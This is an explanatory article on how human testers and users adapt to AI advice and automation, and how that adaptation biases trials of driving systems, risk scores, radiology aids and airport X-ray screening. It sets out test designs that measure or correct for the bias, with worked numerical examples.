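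If the log doesn't show who made them, small corrections can distort test data more than late takeovers do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording the machine's proposed action separately from the action taken. Otherwise, when a safety driver gently steers a drifting car back to the middle of the lane, the car's path looks like good automated driving. A system trained on that path would learn from the human's correction without any sign that its own plan had been wrong.

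### Trials that assist only some decisions

In many trials of AI advice, each person decides a random set of cases with the advice and the rest without it. Habits formed in one case carry over to the next, so the comparison may be unfair even though the two groups of cases should be alike.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analysed the problem using the example of judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. A judge in an experiment on an AI risk score is a tester, since researchers use her decisions as evidence about the AI. In an earlier experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu prove that this assumption fails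 if the judge's readiness to follow the score depends on earlier cases.

They consider three ways in which that could happen. A judge may follow the score more readily after seeing it often, less readily after many high-risk warnings, or less readily after seeing it make mistakes. To show the consequences, they compare two ways of dividing cases between two identical judges. Either both judges see the score in half of their cases, or one always sees it and the other never does. If readiness grows with exposure, showing the score in half of each judge's cases underestimates the effect of always showing it by

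a · b / 2

Here a is the increase in the judge's probability of following the score from no exposure to full exposure, and b is the average difference between the score's recommendations and the judge's own decisions. Suppose a is 0.4 and the score recommends detaining 30 percentage points more defendants than the judge would detain alone. The trial then underestimates the effect on detentions by 6 points. If the judge instead tires of the warnings, the trial overestimates the effect, by 3 points with the same numbers and a warning in half of the cases.

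The researchers who ran the Wisconsin trial tested for such carry-over and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu explain why the test could have missed it. The test reshuffled which cases came with a score but kept the overall share the same. If the judge responds to the average share of cases with a score, that average hardly changes after enough cases, whatever their order, so the test could miss even a large adaptation.

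Raji and Liu also used the trial's data to simulate several judges who followed these rules. Varying how often each simulated judge saw the score changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results show how much the design could matter if judges behaved this way, but they aren't evidence that real judges do.

### Four effects of AI advice

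Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, extend this analysis to include whether decisions turn out well, and define four effects that a trial could estimate. An invented example illustrates them.

Suppose people make yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Without seeing its advice, they choose the same answer as the AI in 60% of cases. When they first see advice, agreement rises to 70%. After a long period of seeing advice on every case, it reaches 90%. This last increase of 20 percentage points, or 0.2, is the carry-over from earlier exposure.

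A person who agrees with the AI is right 90% of the time, and one who disagrees is right 10% of the time. The accuracy of someone who has never had advice is therefore

0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 58%

By the same calculation, accuracy is 66% for someone who sees advice for the first time and 82% after long exposure.

| Effect | Comparison at the same moment | Size in the example (percentage points) |
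|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had advice, against never had it | 82 − 58 = +24 |
| Immediate | Has advice for the first time, against never had it | 66 − 58 = +8 |
| Habituation | Always had advice, against has it for the first time | 82 − 66 = +16 |
| Skilling | Had advice until now but not this time, against never had it | 58 − 58 = 0 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The skilling effect is zero here because the example assumes that people decide as well after the advice is removed as they did before they had it. It would be negative if they had lost skill. The Polish colonoscopy study tried to measure something similar, but it had no comparison group of doctors who worked during the same months and had never used the AI.

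Comparing people who are used to the advice with people who are new to it, at the same moment in a trial, separates adaptation from other changes. If the benefit of advice grows during the trial, people may have habituated to it, or the advice may now help even first-time users more, perhaps because the cases have become harder.

Now suppose a trial shows advice in a random half of each person's decisions. Exposure is half as great, so the carry-over is only 10 points and agreement settles at 80% when people see advice. Their accuracy is then 74% with advice and 58% without. The trial reports a benefit of 16 percentage points, when the benefit of always having advice would be 24. The long-run bias is

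−(1 − p) · (2μ − 1) · β = −0.5 · 0.8 · 0.2 = −0.08

or minus 8 percentage points. Here p is the share of decisions with advice, μ is the AI's accuracy and β is the carry-over. The middle term appears because agreeing with this AI instead of disagreeing raises the chance of being right from 10% to 90%.

The bias is smaller in a short trial, because habits take time to form. If 90% of a person's accumulated exposure carries over from each decision to the next, a trial with 28 decisions per person underestimates the average benefit over those decisions by about 5 points. It underestimates the benefit at the end of the trial by almost 10 points, because its result also includes early decisions, made before the habit had formed.

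The direction of the bias depends on how people adapt. In the example, people come to agree with the AI whether or not it is right, which Wang and Baiocchi treat as growing automation bias. Under alert fatigue, people trust the AI less after each mistake they notice. With a carry-over of −0.2, the trial would overestimate the benefit, but only by 0.8 points, because an AI that is right 90% of the time makes few mistakes for people to notice. If people instead learn to accept good advice and reject bad advice, the trial underestimates the benefit by 10 points, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

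A carry-over of 0.2 is the largest Wang and Baiocchi simulate, not an estimate from real people. With a carry-over of 0.05, the long-run bias from growing automation bias would be only 2 points. They also assume no skilling effect in their formulas. If people got worse at deciding without advice, the unassisted half of the trial would be a poor baseline that made the AI look more helpful.

Few researchers measure any of this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI advice and found that 51, or 19%, took explicit steps to assess whether effects changed with exposure or persisted after the advice stopped. The count of 51 is approximate because this was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the searching and screening. One of the researchers then checked the details the tool extracted and corrected 36 of its answers to the question about repeated exposure. Every trial included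 people who received advice more than once, and the typical number of decisions per person was 28. In 52 of the trials, advice was assigned separately to each decision, as in the example.

### Valid for what?

Whether adaptation makes a result wrong depends on what the test is for. If a car will eventually drive without a human, its developers need to know the real error rate. In the first example, the real rate was 0.30 dangerous errors per km, so a recorded rate of 0.18 would mislead them, however skilfully the safety driver had prevented accidents.

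A hospital that plans to give its radiologists AI advice every day needs to know how well they will decide after months of use, so data on adapted behaviour is the right data. In the worked example, their accuracy would be 82%. A short trial with radiologists new to the AI would give 66% and might lead the hospital to reject a useful system.

Adaptation can make a test better for one purpose and worse for another. In that example, people with long exposure make better decisions than newcomers because they follow a mostly correct AI more often, but they reject only 1 of every 10 wrong recommendations, while newcomers reject 3. If a hospital used rejections to monitor the AI, the AI would seem to improve even though its accuracy stayed at 90%.

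Experienced testers may not be good substitutes for experienced users either. What people learn depends on the errors they see, and a tester who has spent weeks with an unfinished system may have learned to distrust warnings that will be reliable in the finished one. Raji and Liu's analysis implies the same, because a test with a lower warning threshold or a less accurate AI can produce different habits. Testers' adapted behaviour is the right data only if they have had roughly the same exposure to roughly the same errors as the people who will use the system.

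There is no such group of users for Kowol and colleagues' semantic drivers, because no customer will drive by a network's labelled picture. Engineers can therefore learn little about how any product will perform from a driver's skill at recognising phantom objects in that picture. The safety driver's job, however, exists outside the simulator, and a company might reasonably want to know how an experienced safety driver performs with a new car. It would need to report that result separately from the car's error rate.

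Most workplaces have both newcomers and experienced staff. If a fifth of a hospital's radiologists were using the AI for the first time and the rest had used it for a long time, the expected accuracy in the example would be 0.2 · 66 + 0.8 · 82, or about 79%. A hospital with a different mix of staff from a trial's could not calculate its own expected accuracy if the trial reported only the average for its participants.

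## Test designs that measure or limit adaptation

Researchers must plan before a trial begins if they want to report separate results for newcomers and experienced users. When people test an AI for errors, researchers can try to keep the testers' reactions steady, or let them change and measure the change. They can also count errors without relying on anyone's reactions. Few researchers have tried these designs on testers of AI, so most of the evidence comes from airport security officers and from laboratory participants who operated a robot.

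### Practice before recording

The simplest precaution is to let people practise until their behaviour settles. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, studied how long this takes. They had 20 people take a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue course. Participants could steer with a joystick or click on a map and let the robot drive itself. In one group only the operator could switch between the two modes, while in the other the robot's software could also switch.

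Before the recorded trials, participants had to complete a training course within a time limit and without a collision, while handling a distracting task and a noisy sensor. The training took 20 to 25 minutes. Participants then did the same mission five times. The experiment lasted about 75 minutes.

| Who could switch modes | First trial | Fifth trial | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
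| Operator or robot | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

By the fifth trial, participants had closed only 50% to 60% of the gap to the expert, so Chiou and colleagues conclude that performance had not levelled off. The expert was one of the experimenters and did a single trial in each mode, so the benchmark is rough. Some participants may have levelled off at a slower pace than the expert's.

In the group whose robot could switch modes by itself, the average number of switches per trial fell from 6.0 to 3.7. Participants may have learned to leave the robot alone, though the drop was significant only in a one-tailed test. In earlier research by Chiou and colleagues, robots that could switch modes sometimes did better. The two groups performed equally well in the new experiment, and the team now thinks part of the earlier advantage arose because participants were still learning.

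A fixed practice time is easy to schedule, but some testers will be less skilled than others when recording begins. Having testers practice until they meet a criterion, such as completing a course without collisions, ensures a minimum skill level. However, slow learners then see more of the AI's errors before recording begins, so testers with equal skill may have adapted by different amounts.

Chiou and colleagues suggest monitoring performance during training until it is steady, but this can end practice too early. In the invented learning curve from the first section, sudden brakings fall from 10 on the first drive towards a final level of 2. If practice ends once the count changes by less than 5% from one drive to the next, it stops after the eighth drive, when the count is 3, still 50% above its final level.

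Another drawback of practising with the AI under test is that testers may adapt to it before recording starts, as Kowol and colleagues' drivers may have done. Semantic drivers could instead practise with correct labels, which CARLA can supply. They would learn the pedals and the colours without learning the network's typical mistakes, and researchers could record their reactions to it from the first minute.

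Researchers also have to choose between new and experienced testers. Chiou and colleagues note that experienced operators need less training and vary less, but that results from them may not apply to novices. New testers have not yet learned which errors to ignore, but they may miss errors because they lack skill. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes visual expertise as taking many hours to develop, and many objects look very different in an X-ray image. Someone who has never driven using a labelled picture probably has a similar difficulty. It therefore makes sense to test both groups with the same version of the AI and report their results separately.

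### The order of AI versions

When the same testers try several versions, adaptation can make the later ones look better. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, but testers adapt, so they record 10, 6, 4.7 and 4 interventions in four successive sessions. If they use A twice and then B twice, they record 16 interventions for A and 8.7 for B.

The order A, B, B, A would cancel out the effect of a steady decline. Here most of the change comes early, so A gets 14 interventions and B gets 10.7. Researchers can correct this by having another pair of testers use the order B, A, A, B. If both pairs adapt at the same rate, each version gets 24.7 interventions in total. Real pairs will differ, so researchers need several pairs and should assign the orders at random.

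Three networks can be tested in six possible orders. Kowol and colleagues had only one pair of drivers, so they could not have used all six, but they could have picked a network at random before each drive. The 24 hours of driving in their second campaign would have allowed more than 140 ten-minute drives, enough to spread practice almost evenly over the three networks.

Testers can carry habits from one version to the next even when the order is random. A driver who learns from a poor network that small blobs are phantoms may also ignore them when using a better network. Researchers can avoid this by giving each tester only one version, but they need many more testers because people differ in skill. For experiments in which everyone tries every condition, Chiou and colleagues recommend at most three, since each additional condition adds practice and boredom.

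### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring adaptation directly with a trial in which people start and stop receiving AI advice at different times. A small version could last three weeks and have 60 participants. The last column follows their formula for dividing participants, which minimizes the largest possible error in the estimates.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | People |
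|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | 11 |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | 13 |
| Start in week 2 | No AI | AI | AI | 10 |
| Start in week 3 | No AI | No AI | AI | 11 |
| Stop in week 2 | AI | No AI | No AI | 7 |
| Stop in week 3 | AI | AI | No AI | 8 |

Comparing the "always" group with the "start in week 3" group at the start of week 3 isolates the habituation effect. At that point, both groups have the AI, work on the same kinds of cases and have been in the trial for two weeks, but only the "always" group has used the AI before.

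The newcomers soon gain experience, so the first decisions of the week are the most informative. In Wang and Baiocchi's own version, each step is a single decision instead of a week.

The main drawback of this design is that it needs many people. With 11 in each group, and accuracy that typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, the 95% confidence interval for the habituation effect would extend about 9 points either way. A trial of this size could detect a 16-point effect, like the one in the previous section's example, but would probably miss a 5-point effect.

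Researchers who only want to know the AI's average benefit may get a more accurate estimate by randomising each decision than by running a staggered trial, even though the estimate is biased. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who agree with the AI more often as they get used to it. The staggered trial became the more accurate design at about 175 people with the strongest carry-over they tried, and at about 3,700 with the weakest. But researchers who randomise each decision can't estimate habituation without further assumptions about how people change.

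Wang and Baiocchi support the design with proofs and simulations but have not run such a trial. They cite earlier research by Hohnhold and colleagues, who used staggered starts to study how people's reactions to online advertisements change with exposure.

The design also requires that the AI stay the same and that participants not influence one another. Test teams often break both conditions, because engineers release updates and drivers talk about the car's faults. A company could keep one version unchanged on a few cars for the comparison. To keep drivers from influencing others on a different schedule, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to a schedule, which makes the trial even larger.

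If a company hires all its drivers in advance and assigns their starting dates at random, it can compare newcomers and veterans on the same software and routes without worrying that the better drivers started first. Until their starting dates, safety drivers could drive manually. Semantic drivers need a labelled picture to drive, so they could use one with correct labels.

### Inserting known errors

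If engineers insert a known number of errors at random moments, the share that testers expose estimates q, the probability that an error enters the record. In the previous section's example, the recorded rate fell from 0.27 to 0.18 errors per km, either because the testers had adapted or because the network had improved. Engineers could tell which by inserting errors, because the share that testers exposed would fall from 90% to 60% if they had adapted and stay at 90% if the network had improved.

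If testers expose 60 of 100 inserted errors in the later period, the 95% interval for q is about 50% to 70%. The real rate would be somewhere between 0.26 and 0.36, even if engineers knew the recorded rate exactly.

Airports have used this method for years under the name *threat image projection*. The system adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer presses a button on seeing a suspicious object, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the basic idea already appeared in a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

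*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the largest set of evidence here. It analysed almost 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who found more inserted threats were also more likely to pass covert tests, in which they had to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. The odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high for officers who scored one standard deviation higher on inserted threats.

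Scoring individual officers takes many insertions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and 0.7 is a common minimum. To reach that level, the airport needed about 100 insertions per officer in the early years. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 357 per officer in the first half-year and 728 in the last. A test team with few drivers can measure a change in the whole team's detection more easily than a change in one person's.

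Inserted threats can reveal changes in detection within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which officers under a high workload began to find fewer inserted threats after ten minutes. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance develops over time.

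Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, the officers found a growing share of the inserted threats. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, which means many could have stayed in use for a long time. The officers may have come to recognise these images, or they may have become more skilled, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Drivers in an AI test could also learn to recognise the inserted errors, and would then seem to stay alert while they overlooked more of the real ones.

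Inserted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on detection seems modest. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 officers and found that threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot. It estimates that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

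Inserting errors almost certainly changes testers' behaviour. At airports this is partly the intention, because people often miss rare targets. If an AI makes an error in 1 of every 100 scenes and engineers insert errors in another 3, testers meet four times as many errors as before. They will probably be more alert and trust the AI less. Engineers can still estimate the real error rate, as long as testers find real and inserted errors equally often. But the testers' detection rate would not apply to a test without inserted errors.

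Inserted false alarms could have the opposite effect, because a semantic driver who sees more phantoms has more reason to ignore small blobs. A few extra phantoms would change little if the network already produces 95 for every 5 real pedestrians, but with a good network they could create a habit the driver would not otherwise have.

Feedback can change behaviour too. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe after feedback that it contains no artificial threat. Test teams could delay the feedback until the end of a session. They could also give some testers no insertions and compare the two groups' records. The airport researchers did not make this comparison.

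In a simulator, engineers can safely make a car overlook a pedestrian, which they can't do on a public road. They can remove the pedestrian's label for two seconds, or copy in a phantom object from an earlier drive.

### Replaying drives against the true scene

A simulator can also reveal the errors the AI makes by itself. CARLA tracks every pedestrian's position, so software can compare each recorded frame of the network's picture with the true scene. It might count a miss whenever a pedestrian is in plain view within 40 metres of the car and the network labels less than half of that pedestrian for at least half a second. It can count phantoms similarly.

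These counts do not depend on the tester. Suppose a network misses 200 pedestrians in the first ten hours of driving and 200 in the last ten, but interventions due to misses fall from 20 to 10. The network has not improved, so the drivers have probably adapted, unless the later misses happened to be less dangerous.

Replay does not show which errors were dangerous. A count of every missed pedestrian would include many who never came near the car's path. This may be why the many misses in fog led to few interventions in Kowol and colleagues' weather study.

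If engineers count only the misses in which the car was less than, say, three seconds from reaching the pedestrian, the count depends on how the tester drives. A car travelling at 10 metres per second reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in two seconds. If the tester has learned to distrust the network and approaches at 5 metres per second, the car takes four seconds, and the same miss no longer counts.

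To avoid this, engineers could run a software driver, which never adapts, through the same scenes using the network's picture and count how often it hits someone. The result would depend on how they programmed it to brake and on whether the simulated pedestrians step out of the way. They could also show a sample of the misses to people who have never used the network and ask them to brake when they see danger. Comparing their responses with those of veterans watching the same clips would be an easy way to estimate habituation, although people may react differently to a clip than when driving.

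On real roads, nobody has a perfect record of where everyone was. People can label recorded video afterwards, but an hour at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames. The labelers may also become less careful with practice, particularly if software suggests the labels.

### Two independent observers

Evaluators without a complete list of errors can use two observers to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a new catch is marked.

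Suppose one observer finds 40 errors in a week of recorded driving and another finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second observer found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If that observer also found half of all errors, the total is

40 · 30 / 20 = 60

Together the observers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, and both missed an estimated 10. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70 for the total, so the number of undiscovered errors could be from about 0 to 20.

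The estimate assumes that the errors one observer finds are no easier than average for the other to find, but in practice some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each observer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| Errors | Found by each observer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 40 | 32 |
| 50 hard | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 34 |

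The estimate is 50 · 50 / 34, or about 74. The observers found 66 different errors, so they would think they had missed about 8, but they had missed 34. The two lists overlap heavily because both consist mainly of errors that are easy to find.

Adaptation can cause the same problem. If two safety drivers have learned to ignore a certain hesitation, neither will list it, and the estimated total will fall as if the engineers had fixed it. One observer should therefore be new to the AI or work from different information, such as the original video instead of the labelled picture.

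The observers must also work separately. A passenger who notices an error because the driver grabs the wheel adds to the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If one observer mainly watches the left side of the road and the other the right, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. The estimate is also too high if the engineers miss that two differently worded notes describe the same error. If they overlook 5 of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

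### Checking reviewers without the AI

When people review work with an AI's help, their scores don't show what they could find alone. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose periodically testing reviewers without their automated checker, on new cases with known answers. The cases should include both correct work and errors, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

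Their invented example shows what such tests could reveal. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of correct work finds 50% of errors alone and 91% with the checker. In terms of sensitivity, d′ is 1.645 alone and 2.99 with the checker. If the reviewer and the checker provide independent evidence and the reviewer uses both well, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

1.645² + 2.5² ≈ 2.99²

The checker's own sensitivity here is 2.5, so at the same rate of wrong rejections it would find 80% of errors alone. If a reviewer who can find half of the errors alone also finds only 80% with the checker's help, they may be copying it, or the two may tend to miss the same errors.

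These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who finds half of the errors from one who finds 90%, but not to detect a slight decline between two tests. Increasing the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

Gan and Gan suggest requiring a minimum amount of unaided work, and having anyone who falls below it work under supervision before returning, as American rules require for nuclear reactor operators. An operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take a test every year. There is some evidence that recent practice helps. In a study of 126 airline pilots, it predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. However,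 nobody assigned the pilots different amounts of practice, and Gan and Gan have not tried their proposal in an organisation.

People who know they are taking a test will probably concentrate harder than usual, so an unaided test is better evidence of ability than of everyday attention. Test teams can learn more by also inserting errors into ordinary work. A reviewer who finds 90% of errors in the unaided test but only 60% of similar inserted errors still has the skill and is probably not looking closely enough in ordinary work.

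### What a test report should state

Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, argue that safety assessments should treat the driver and the automation as one system. Readers can't interpret the result of such an assessment without knowing what experience the driver had. Words like "trained" or "experienced" are too vague, so reports should give hours, dates and counts.

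| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Earlier experience | Driver A had 300 hours with older versions; driver B had none |
| Practice before recording | Two hours each, with correct labels |
| Exposure when each event occurred | Driver A's fifth intervention came after 14 hours and about 220 phantoms |
| Order of versions | Drawn by lot before each drive |
| Software updates | None during the test |
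| Instructions and feedback | Take over if a collision seems likely; feedback after each session |
| Interventions without an AI error | 3, reported separately |
| Interventions early and late | 18 in the first 20 hours, 10 in the last 20 |
| Inserted errors exposed early and late | 45 of 50, then 31 of 50 |

In this example, recorded interventions fell by 44%. The share of inserted errors that the drivers exposed fell from 90% to 62%, which by itself would reduce interventions by 31%. Adaptation could therefore explain most of the decline, and with so few interventions, chance could easily explain the rest. Readers could not have worked this out from the total of 28 interventions alone.

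Teams that lack the resources to insert errors can still report the hours, the order of versions and the dates of updates, usually from existing logs. They should identify testers by a code and avoid using the figures to punish them. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores on inserted threats. Such a scheme gives testers a reason to get better at recognising inserted errors, even if they get no better at finding real ones.
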